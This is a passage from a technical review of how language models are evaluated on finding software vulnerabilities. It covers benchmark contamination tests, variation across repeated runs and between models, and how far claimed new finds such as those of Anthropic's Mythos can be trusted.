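| Average | 21.0% | 20.5% | −0.5 |

The researchers report no clear sign of contamination because the average hardly moved, but that average combines three small drops with one larger gain. Each model analysed each version only once, so changes of this size could easily be random, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect of memory in any one model.

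The test rules out a memorisation effect as large as the one the researchers produced deliberately by fine-tuning three open models on the benchmark itself. Fine-tuning raised the models' F1 scores by 47 to 72 points, and altering the code then lowered them by 44 to 77 points, removing most or all of the gain. This control shows that the test can detect memorisation. However, fine-tuning on the exact answers is a much stronger form of exposure than training once on a CVE record among billions of other documents.

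### The Zero-CoT Probe

A model that reasons before answering may solve both the original and the altered item, which would hide that it had memorised the original. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, try to prevent this with the Zero-CoT Probe, which removes the chain of thought (CoT), the steps that a model writes before its answer. They built it for questions with numerical content, mainly mathematics, and did not test it on vulnerability detection.

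The method creates an altered copy of each question, with a new story and new numbers but the same solution steps. For example, a question about a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages per inch becomes one about a 15-inch stack of five notebooks with 90 pages per inch, which changes the answer from 160 to 270. The model must then answer both versions immediately. To enforce this, the researchers start an open model's response with "The final answer is" and forbid any explanation in a closed model's prompt. A model that has memorised "160" should do better on the original, while one that can do the arithmetic internally should do about equally well on both.

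A statistical test gives the probability $p$ of seeing at least such an advantage for the original questions if there were no contamination. The researchers convert this into a score called Contamination Confidence:

$$B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \quad \text{if } p \le 1/e, \text{ otherwise } B = 1 \qquad\qquad C = \frac{B}{B+1}$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination over no contamination. If $p = 0.01$, $B$ is about 8 and $C$ is about 0.89. If $p = 0.05$, the usual threshold for statistical significance, $C$ is only 0.71. The lowest possible value of $C$ is 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination.

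The accuracy without reasoning was:

| | Altered | Original | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions known to be in the training data** | | | |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 21.7% | 29.7% | 0.993 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 31.3% | 49.3% | 1.000 |
| **Questions published after the training cutoff** | | | |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 18.3% | 16.0% | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 22.2% | 23.3% | 0.500 |
| **Training data unknown** | | | |
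| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 53.0% | 55.7% | 0.855 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 32.9% | 38.0% | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1, GSM8K | 53.7% | 54.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | 37.6% | 39.6% | 0.549 |

The probe gave the right result in all four cases with a known answer. It also worked when the researchers reworded the original questions but kept their numbers. Such rewording defeats most tests that look for exact text. The researchers make no claim about why GPT-5.1 appears clean, and they have no independent evidence about its training data.

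The score can rise with the number of questions even when the contamination stays the same, so it does not measure how severe the contamination is, although Lan and colleagues partly present it that way. In one of their experiments, a gap of about ten points gave a score of 0.578 with 50 questions, 0.794 with 100 and 1.000 with 1,000. The score also assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test, and even then it is an upper limit on the probability of contamination rather than an estimate.

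When the researchers let Qwen2.5-Math reason normally, the signal disappeared. The model scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K questions and 96.2% on the altered ones. They conclude that reasoning masks memorisation. That is true, but the similar scores also mean that memorisation was not raising the model's ordinary score on these questions, perhaps because the questions had become too easy for it. In other experiments, fine-tuning on reworded test questions did raise ordinary scores.

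Lan and colleagues say that the probe could be extended to any task with a suitable set of altered items, but such items would be difficult to make for vulnerability detection. Changing the numbers in a mathematics question changes its answer, so a memorised answer becomes wrong. If evaluators only renamed the variables in a vulnerable function, the answer would stay the same, and a model that still recognised the case would pass both versions. The altered version would need a different answer, such as a different faulty method. Removing the reasoning would be easier, since many zero-shot prompts for vulnerability detection already ask for only a yes or no.

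### Tests on reasoning models

The training that produces reasoning models can also weaken the evidence that probability tests rely on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models by training them on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish these questions from the other half.

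After this fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The problems in this stage did not include the test questions. For a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the averages over the six benchmarks were:

| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy | AUROC of the loss test |
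|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 38.4% | |
| Contaminated | No | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| Clean | Yes | 40.5% | |
| Contaminated | Yes | 45.6% | 61.3% |

Reinforcement learning removed more than half of the loss test's advantage over guessing, but the contaminated model kept a lead of about five points. The paper puts this remaining inflation at 7.14 points by comparing the model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. LiRA, a stronger test that also uses a comparison model, still worked fairly well, though its score fell from 89.1% to 80.1%.

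Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model had forgotten the questions during the extra training. Continued fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself does. They traced the effect to "clipping", a common rule that limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. Without clipping, the loss test's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. In their analysis, clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions rise to about the same level as on those it has trained on.

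Detectors did worse when contamination was the last step in training. The researchers fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on test questions with worked reasoning, which raised one model's accuracy from 48.4% to 60.1%. The best detector, LiRA, had an average AUROC of about 60% across the four models (the paper's figure of 58.74% leaves out the largest one). The models had also become more confident on unseen questions, apparently because they had learned a way of reasoning that suited both seen and unseen questions. This makes contamination hard to define, since part of the gain may be real skill at that type of question.

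These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that vulnerability benchmarks behave the same way. An evaluator with an open model can at least measure the probability it assigns to the vulnerable code itself, whereas Wang and colleagues assumed that the detectors had no access to the worked answers used in training. Still, most leading models now go through reinforcement learning, and if a probability test finds no sign of memorisation in such a model, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

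### How security researchers deal with contamination

Because the tests are so weak, readers depend on a paper's authors to say when contamination was possible. Authors seldom do, according to *Chasing Shadows*, a paper that appeared at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. It reviews all 72 papers centred on language models that four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers did the reviews, with two assigned to each paper.

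They looked for nine common problems, one of which was data leakage. This covers test data in the training data, as well as training on data that would not be available in practice:

| Data leakage | Papers | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 | 7 |
| Present in part of the study | 5 | 2 |
| Likely | 27 | 1 |
| Total | 47 (65%) | 10 (21% of the 47) |

The largest group, "likely", contains 27 papers. The label typically means that the test data was online before the model's training cutoff, so leakage was possible but not demonstrated. Only one of the 27 papers discussed leakage, the lowest share of any group. The survey covers security research in general, and only 15 of the papers are about detecting vulnerabilities.

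To measure how much leakage could inflate scores, the researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, on three vulnerability datasets and added part of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 8 to 11 points, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the leak. Simple memorisation would have roughly this effect. A model with an F1 score of 60% that gets a fifth of the test perfectly right and does no better on the rest would score about 68%. As with RustMizan's control, the model was trained on the labels themselves ten times, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a large model would gain from having the same code in its pretraining data.

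The survey recommends using test cases from after the training cutoff, or else memory tests like the one on PrimeVul. It also states that a clear drop in performance on later cases may indicate the absence of leakage. This is backwards, because a model that had memorised the older cases would probably do worse on the later ones.

*BenchGuard* (Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed specifically for benchmarks built from public vulnerability databases. Its first layer searches the training data for near-duplicates of test records, filters out standard phrases that make unrelated records look alike, scores the remaining similarity, and weights the training records accordingly. The second layer applies statistical tests to a model's answers to find patterns that real reasoning would be unlikely to produce at the model's level of accuracy.

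In five experiments, overlap between training and test records raised scores, but only on the overlapping records. This is the main evidence that the gain came from leakage rather than a better model. A controlled experiment that injected contamination separated the gain into two mechanisms. A conventional machine learning pipeline with carefully managed data also beat a combination of five neural encoders (models that turn text into numbers for a classifier) by more than 13 percentage points. Mahmud and colleagues take this as a sign that model complexity matters less than people assume.

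All of this work concerns systems whose training data the evaluator controls. Evaluators can't apply the first layer to a commercial model whose training data is secret, so they have only the second. The results support the idea that overlap inflates scores on security benchmarks, but they don't measure how much it inflates the zero-shot scores of large models.

### When memory doesn't lead to the right verdict

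A model that has clearly memorised a case may still answer incorrectly. It may have memorised the text of ZipUtil without linking it to the CVE record, or it may associate ZipUtil with a past flaw but fail to identify which version is in the prompt.

*JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, shows that models don't always score higher on cases they may have seen in training. For each model, it separates the CVE records published before the training cutoff from those published later. For the most capable commercial models, up to 59% of the test set was in the earlier group. Yet on a sample of 200 cases, the four strongest of these models all had higher F1 scores on the later group. The paper suggests that the earlier group contains harder cases. F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable code in each group, so the comparison can't rule out a benefit from memorisation, but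 any such benefit was too small to outweigh the other differences between the groups.

Evaluators could combine two of the tests to examine more closely whether memorisation helps a model detect vulnerabilities. They would first ask the model to name the CVE record for each function in a benchmark, which identifies some of the memorised cases. They would then alter all the code, as in the comparison of old and new vulnerabilities, and check whether detection falls further for the cases identified as memorised than for the rest.

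## Repeated runs and different models on the same code

Many evaluations, including RustMizan's comparison of original and altered code, run a model only once on each case, but a second run with the same code and instructions can end differently. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can diverge after a few words. An agent's runs can diverge further, because which file it opens first affects what it reads afterwards.

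A single pass doesn't show whether a detector misses the same flaws every time or different ones each time. Suppose detector A always finds the same 50 of 100 flaws, while detector B has a 50% chance of finding each flaw in every pass. Both find about 50 in one pass. After four passes, A has still found only 50, but B has found about 94, because the chance of missing a given flaw four times is one in 16. Running B again is therefore worthwhile, but a developer needs a different detector to find the flaws A misses.

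Tests on rewritten code are also less reliable when the model runs only once on each version. If a model finds a flaw half the time, then in a quarter of such tests it will find the flaw in the original and miss it in a version with renamed variables, even if the names make no difference.

### The chance of at least one detection

Suppose an evaluator runs $n$ passes and the detector finds a certain flaw in $c$ of them. If someone draws $k$ of those passes at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the detection is

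$$\text{success}(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ passes come from the $n-c$ that missed the flaw. For a flaw found in two of four passes, the chance of detecting it with one pass is $1 - 2/4 = 1/2$. Only one of the six ways to pick two passes out of four picks both misses, so the chance with two passes is $1 - 1/6 = 5/6$. Any three passes must include a detection, so the chance with three is 1.

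The 5/6 describes these four passes and doesn't predict the next two. If the true chance of finding the flaw is one half in every pass, at least one of two new passes will find it with probability $1 - (1/2)^2 = 3/4$. The formula overestimates the probability for this flaw, but it gives 1/2, an underestimate, when a flaw with the same true chance turns up in only one of the four passes. These errors cancel on average, so the formula works well for a whole benchmark. But it can't reveal flaws that no pass found. A detector with a 10% chance per pass of finding a flaw misses it four times in a row about 66% of the time.

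### HoF-Bench

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeated passes on real vulnerabilities. They all worked for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* is named after AISLE's public "Hall of Fame", which in July 2026 listed 287 CVE records credited to the company's systems. The benchmark uses 95 of these records, from eight open-source projects. Four are written in C (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), and the other four are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

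For each CVE record, the model under test receives between one and seven files, including the one with the flaw, but no description of what is wrong. It can report up to five findings per pass. Three rounds of review by a language model and a final decision by an arbiter then remove weak findings. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compares the remaining findings with the CVE record without being told which model produced them. A finding counts only if it identifies the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact as the record. A lucky guess is much less likely to meet this standard than the one Dozono and colleagues used.

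Ten small or cheap models each made four passes over every case, with and without an added briefing on the code, for 7,600 runs in total. The number of CVEs that each model found at least once in four passes was:

| CVEs found, of 95 | With briefing | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52 | 48 |
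| Qwen 3.6 35B | 50 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38 | 36 |

The best model found 65 CVEs, or 68%. These totals depend heavily on the number of passes, since four passes found about 12 to 20 more CVEs per model than one. Of the combinations of model, CVE and briefing setting that succeeded at least once, 62% failed in at least one of the four passes. On average, a single pass found 68% of what all four found. These last two percentages imply that the unreliable combinations succeeded in about half of their passes, like the flaw in the worked example.

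Running the same model repeatedly has limits, though. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each detector one overall strength and each CVE one difficulty. A detector's four passes on the same CVE agreed with one another more than independent passes would under that statistical model. A likely reason is that each detector is unusually good at some CVEs and unusually bad at others, which a single strength score can't represent.

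A mixture of models found more CVEs than repeated passes of one model. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, only three more than four passes of GPT-5.6 luna. But with the briefing, those four models averaged about 60 when each made all four passes itself. The researchers picked the four after seeing the results, which probably makes the mixture look slightly better than it is. Together, all forty passes with the briefing found 84 CVEs.

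The 68% detection rate is probably too high for vulnerabilities in general. An AI system had already found every flaw in the benchmark, so it excludes flaws that such systems can't find. The test also gave the models the right files, which removed much of the work of searching a project. The benchmark has no safe cases, so it can't measure the false alarm rate. The judge and five of the ten detectors are OpenAI models, and nobody has checked the judge's decisions by hand. AISLE chose the cases and designed the scanning procedure, and it has an interest in showing that a good procedure makes cheap models effective. It has published the data and raw results, so others can check them.

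### Results by language and the effect of context

Models did far better on the web applications than on C code. With the briefing, the results were:

| | CVEs | Median model found | Best model found | No model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 (81%) | 24 (100%) | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 (63%) | 19 (73%) | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 (31%) | 28 (62%) | 9 |

The gap between the languages doesn't seem to be explained by their different types of flaw, although most memory errors are in C and most SQL injection is in PHP. Authorisation and authentication flaws occur in all three languages, and on average 8.1 of the ten models found each one in JavaScript, compared with 5.8 in PHP and 3.0 in C. Flaws were also harder to find in larger source files, even within C.

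It is too early to blame the C language itself. The benchmark has only eight projects, and only the task-board application WeKan appears to be written mainly in JavaScript, so the JavaScript figures may reflect WeKan more than the language. OpenSSL and curl have also had years of expert review, which has presumably removed many of the easier flaws. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the files supplied for the web applications usually show where untrusted data enters, while the C flaws depend on conditions that build up over many function calls.

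The briefing was meant to supply some of that missing context. Before the search for vulnerabilities, a model summarised the component's purpose, entry points and data flow, and could request up to three searches of the repository. With the briefing, 514 of the 950 combinations of model and CVE succeeded, compared with 493 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 fewer to 47 more, so the true effect could be zero. The number of CVEs that every model missed fell from 16 to 11.

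The added context also produced more findings to review. After merging duplicates, the models reported 2,088 findings with the briefing and 1,664 without it, or 4.1 and 3.4 per rediscovered CVE. The briefing thus added 424 findings and 21 rediscoveries, or about 20 findings per additional rediscovery, far more than either average. Nobody checked the findings that matched no CVE, so some may describe real flaws outside the answer key.

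Deeper review made little difference either. Using three reviews and an arbiter instead of a single review raised the number of successful combinations from 974 to 1,007. The full procedure also rejected 645 findings that shallower versions would have kept, including 70 that the judge accepted as exact matches.

### Whether a model finds the same flaws twice

HoF-Bench measures how often a model repeats its correct findings, but not how often it repeats its mistakes. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) examined both more directly in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript applications, using the same instruction for all 250 runs.

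The answer key consists of 44 findings from Snyk Code, a static analysis tool. The researchers work for Snyk, the company that sells it, and they acknowledge that the study measures agreement with their product rather than accuracy. Snyk Code gives the same output every time, so the company also benefits commercially from evidence that language models do not. Its results by configuration were:

| | Reference findings repeated in all five passes | Extra findings | Extra findings seen in only one pass |
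|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, medium effort | 25 of 25 | 5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 25 of 26 | 6 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 26 of 35 | 36 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 29 of 36 | 60 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 29 of 36 | 54 | 46% |
| Total | 134 of 158 (85%) | 161 | 50% |

The models usually repeated findings that matched the answer key, but half of the 161 extra findings never recurred. Part of this difference comes from how the study counted findings. It counted a reference finding as matched whenever the model reported that type of vulnerability anywhere in the application, but counted an extra finding as repeated only if the type, file and line number were all the same. If a model reported the same extra flaw at line 40 in one pass and line 41 in the next, the study counted two findings that never recurred.

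The 85% also leaves out the findings that a configuration never matched. Five configurations were each tested on 44 findings, giving 220 pairs. The configuration matched the finding in all five passes in 134 pairs (61%), in some passes in 24 (11%) and in none in 62 (28%). Results therefore varied much less than in HoF-Bench. Consistent success is easier here because the applications are small, many of their flaws are textbook examples, and the scoring is lenient.

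For these applications, more passes would mainly add work. The published counts imply that, across the five configurations combined, a single pass produced about 71 extra findings on average and all five passes produced 161. Matched findings rose by at most 14% over the same five passes. Keeping only findings that recur in at least three passes would cut the extra findings from 161 to 57 and retain at least 134 of the 158 matched findings.

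On harder code, however, that filter could discard many correct detections. In HoF-Bench, requiring a detection in every pass would have discarded 62% of the successes. PentesterLab (2026) argues that variation between passes can be an advantage in vulnerability research. It cites a test in which the security firm Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Several passes can cover more of the code if each follows a different lead, though someone still has to check the reported findings.

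Models can report the same false finding in every run. One of Snyk's test applications joins a user name into a database query and passes the result to a function called `dbQuery`. This function only prints the text and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The models still reported SQL injection in all 25 runs, apparently because the code looks like the usual examples.

In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was missing from the answer key, and this one is probably real. Snyk (2026) writes in its post on the study that it is using such results to improve its product. Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score on this application in every pass, but it missed every path traversal finding in the answer key each time. Its steady score therefore didn't mean it could reliably detect those flaws.

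### Three models, one shared issue

In November 2026, Echo, a company that sells software with security fixes already applied, used three models from different developers to search three widely used open-source projects for vulnerabilities. According to its press release, which IT Business Net published as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), the models were Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They raised 446 potential findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo removed repeated reports, unreachable code, documented behaviour and false alarms, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

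Echo concludes that a company relying on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. Echo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its product, Echo Frontier, runs several models. The study can't separate differences between models from ordinary variation between runs, because each model ran only once per project (Smith, 2026, *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*).

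A single model could have produced almost the same overlap with itself. Suppose it makes three independent passes and has a chance $p$ of reporting each issue in any one of them. Among the issues that it reports at least once, the share that it reports exactly once is

$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{1-(1-p)^3}$$

With $p = 0.16$, this share is 83%, the same as Echo's. Scaled to 121 issues, the full comparison is:

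| | Echo's three models | One model, three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Found once | 100 | 101 |
| Found twice | 20 | 19 |
| Found three times | 1 | 1 |

This calculation unrealistically treats all issues as equally easy to find, and it does not show that the three models are interchangeable. HoF-Bench is better evidence that models differ because it compares a mixture of models with repeated passes of each one. Echo would need several passes per model to make the same comparison.

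One of Echo's examples shows two ways a model can miss a flaw. An npm package, a reusable piece of JavaScript, adds files to archives, and 512 bytes of bad input can crash a program that uses it. Mythos found the flaw. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for another kind of attack. Either model might have searched differently on a second run.

The models also disagreed about what counts as a vulnerability. All three identified the same issue in an npm package, but GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour, while Mythos considered it a high-severity flaw and GLM-5.3 a critical one. If Echo counted such cases as found by two models, some of the low overlap comes from models classifying the same issue differently, rather than finding different issues.

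In this study, all three models flagged the same eight of the 446 initial findings, but only one of those survived Echo's filter. Eight cases are too few to estimate how much agreement helps, but they show that a team still has to check findings that several models report. The models rated 55 of the final 121 issues "high" or "critical", and tests confirmed 31 of those at high severity. Attacks on another 11 worked but did less damage than claimed, and attacks on the other 13 failed. GLM-5.3, one of the models under test, wrote the attacks, so some may have failed because it wrote them badly.

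Other comparisons also report limited agreement. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, covers a report by Contrast Security, another vendor of security tools. In *AI Experiment Notes*, Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a public body, ran three generally available models once each on the same software and got 15, 13 and 13 findings, which only partly matched. Safety controls had blocked some of the models' output. The model with 15 findings had also split similar problems into separate entries by location, so any percentage for agreement depends on how the evaluator merges findings.

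### Consistency, agreement and memory

A model will probably find a published flaw in every pass if it has memorised the flaw or if the flaw is easy to work out. With the briefing, all ten models in HoF-Bench found 21 of the CVEs, 18 of them in JavaScript or PHP. These flaws may be easy, well documented or both. Every CVE in the benchmark is public, and Simecek and colleagues acknowledge they can't exclude contamination.

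A model's detections can vary between passes even when they come from memory. The model may only weakly link a function to a past CVE, so the link affects its answer in some passes but not others. An agent that has memorised a flaw also has to open the right file before it can recognise the code. Two detections in four passes could reflect partial memory, analysis that sometimes goes wrong, luck in where the model looked, or some combination of these.

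Developers train their models on much of the same public code and many of the same vulnerability reports, which makes agreement between models weaker evidence of sound analysis. Two models may have memorised the same CVE record, or may react to the same surface pattern, as the Claude models did with `dbQuery`. When models disagree, one model's answer may still come from a report that the other didn't memorise. Echo's issues seem unlikely to come from memorised reports, but only because Echo was still disclosing them privately to the projects' developers, not because of the low overlap.

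Anthropic had used a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system to demonstrate its Mythos model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes tests by the security firm Vidoc in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in three of three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Here too, dates were more informative than repetition, because a model that had memorised Anthropic's account would also have succeeded three times. Opus 4.6 probably had not memorised it, since the model came out before Anthropic published the account.

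A detector can also give inconsistent results without any sign of memorisation. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* examines the company's own benchmark for a type of access control flaw that lets users reach other people's records. Most models found only about 15% of the flaws per scan, and different ones each time. When Semgrep altered the code, the models' answers changed as they should, which suggested that they weren't just recognising familiar snippets. Semgrep sells a detection tool that did better than these models, so its low figures for them deserve some caution.

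Repeated passes can still make a proper memory test more precise. Suppose an evaluator compares detection on 95 original flaws and on altered versions of the same code, and the model has an even chance of finding each flaw in each pass. With one pass per version, random variation between passes gives the difference in detection rates a standard error of about 7 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{95}} \approx 0.073$$

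Four passes per version halve this variation to about 3.6 points. A 10-point effect of memorisation would then be fairly easy to detect, whereas with a single pass the variation could easily hide it.

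## Previously unknown vulnerabilities found in real software

A model cannot have memorised a published answer for a vulnerability that nobody has reported. Anthropic now relies mainly on discoveries of such vulnerabilities to show what its models can do, and it keeps a public count of them. Some developers who received its reports have published their own assessments.

### The argument from new finds

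In their April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's discovery of a previously unknown vulnerability "must be genuine", because nobody can have described the flaw in the training data. The model's scores on their benchmarks were already close to the maximum, and with known vulnerabilities it was hard to tell a new ability from cases where the model "simply remembered the solution". When they asked it to exploit known Linux kernel flaws, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, for example for CVE-2024-1086.

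CyberGym has both problems. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Both the benchmark and its vulnerabilities are public. The earlier comparison by training cutoff found no advantage from memory, but it used much weaker models, so it can't show how much of an 85% score comes from memory.

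A new find does rule out a memorised report of that flaw. Carlini and colleagues also ran the model without internet access, so it couldn't look the flaw up during the search. Other kinds of help from the training data remain possible:

| What the training data might contain | Does a new find rule it out? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A report of this flaw | Yes, if nobody published one before the training cutoff | Compare the dates |
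| A report of nearly the same flaw in related code | No | Search old records for similar functions |
| A repair of the same code elsewhere, without an announcement | No | Search the history of other copies of the code |
| A report that the finders overlooked | No, because the flaw wasn't new | Ask the maintainers |

One of Anthropic's best-known finds closely resembles a vulnerability that was already public. In March 2026, the FreeBSD operating system fixed CVE-2026-4747, which Nicholas Carlini had reported. According to Johnston (2026), the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` in *rpcsec_gss* copied a message into a buffer without checking that it would fit. GCVE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the same kind of overflow in `svcauth_gss_validate`. That function does the same job for the same protocol in MIT Kerberos, a system for proving identity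 over a network.

A model that remembered the 2007 record would have had good reason to check the length in FreeBSD's function. The model may not have remembered it, and a copy with no length check is also one of the easiest flaws to recognise without help. But the possibility makes the find weaker evidence of general skill than the word "unknown" suggests. Evaluators could test whether memory helped by renaming the function, removing other signs of the protocol, and checking whether the model still finds the flaw as often.

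The flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a video library, is harder to explain this way. FFmpeg keeps a table that records which part of a picture each block belongs to, and marks empty entries with a special number. A counter elsewhere can reach the same number, and the program then treats an empty entry as a real one. The error dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it. The model had probably learned in training that special values can collide with real ones, but it had to apply that to two pieces of code that each look reasonable, which would be transfer in the sense used for Zip Slip.

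Unannounced fixes are harder to exclude because they leave no CVE record to search for. A developer may fix shared code in one project with a vague commit message, while another project keeps the old copy. The second project's developers then don't know about the flaw, but the model may have trained on the fix. Anthropic (2026) writes on its disclosure dashboard that some maintainers release fixes without publishing an advisory. Nobody knows how many of the newly found flaws had already been fixed this way in other code.

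A model can also learn about a related flaw during the search. Curl is a widely used program and library for transferring data. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that when curl publishes new CVE records, many researchers immediately give them to their models and search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. A flaw found this way is new, but the researcher has told the model roughly what to look for.

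### Known to someone else

A flaw that is new to the model's developer may already be known to the people who maintain the software. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (September 2026) counted 18 published findings that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

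Such duplicates weaken the argument only if the earlier report or fix was public before the training cutoff. Anthropic often holds a finding for months before reporting it, and someone else may find and fix the flaw in the meantime. In that case the model still discovered the flaw independently, even though it was no longer new when reported. A flaw can also be new to the maintainer even though somebody described it years ago in an obscure bug report, which the model may have seen in training.

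To prove that it had a finding by a certain date, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the finding's full description, and reveals the description later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that the description existed when the hash was published, but not that it was correct. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash itself, so the date the hash became public is better evidence.

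### From a suspicion to a confirmed flaw

Evaluators check benchmark detections against an answer key. A new finding has no answer key, so people confirm it by running the program, asking experts and asking the maintainers. Each method tests something slightly different.

Developers usually confirm a memory error by compiling the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses, and then triggering the error. If the program accesses memory outside a buffer, or memory it has already freed, the tool stops it and prints where this happened. A report that includes the input and the crash log lets anyone repeat the failure. Carlini and colleagues say that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They sent the developers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real.

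A reproducible crash shows that the software has a bug, but not that an attacker can trigger it. The test that causes the crash may call an internal function with values that the rest of the program never passes to it, or combine settings that nobody would use together.

Many serious flaws never cause a crash. A program that accepts a forged certificate or shows a user somebody else's records keeps running normally. Most path traversal and SQL injection flaws don't cause crashes either. To confirm such a flaw, a tester has to demonstrate the forbidden result, which requires knowing what the program is supposed to forbid. Some memory errors also depend on the exact timing of several operations and may not appear in an ordinary test, so the absence of a crash doesn't prove that the code is safe.

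Anthropic's early searches favoured memory errors, partly because they are easy to verify. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records on its dashboard in November 2026 describe reads or writes outside a buffer, or uses of freed memory. The rest include bypassed logins, a forged signature in the wolfSSL cryptography library and path traversal in the Joomla website system. The models evidently find other kinds of flaw too, but most of the evidence concerns flaws that a machine can check.

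Experts review both kinds. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each finding, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 findings, and were within one level of it for 98%.

Maintainers often rated the findings less severe than the model did. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a similar pattern in 27 findings, 13 of which the model had overrated and one underrated. For example, the model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, and an outside firm rated it high. MinIO settled on medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could then only read data.

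These figures come from different sets of findings, so the reviewers may not be as lenient as the contrast suggests. But maintainers know things that the code doesn't contain, such as how people install the program, which users it trusts and which misuse it was never meant to prevent. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes writing this down before a scan in a "threat model", which lists what a project trusts by design and what is out of scope. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because less work went into irrelevant parts of the code.

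### What the 94.2% covers

In November 2026, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attacked Anthropic's results. (Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview.) It set 37,966 findings and a claimed true positive rate of 94.2% against 217 fixes, 419 withdrawals and more than 1,600 duplicates, and asked how the rate could be so high. Anthropic's dashboard gives these totals for 2 November:

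| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any review | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rate is 6,009 divided by 6,376, so it covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms reviewed. Depending on how many of the other 31,590 are real, the share of real bugs among all candidates could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. The reviewed findings are also not a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most severe ones first. The rate also excludes the direct reports, which may contain false positives, according to the dashboard.

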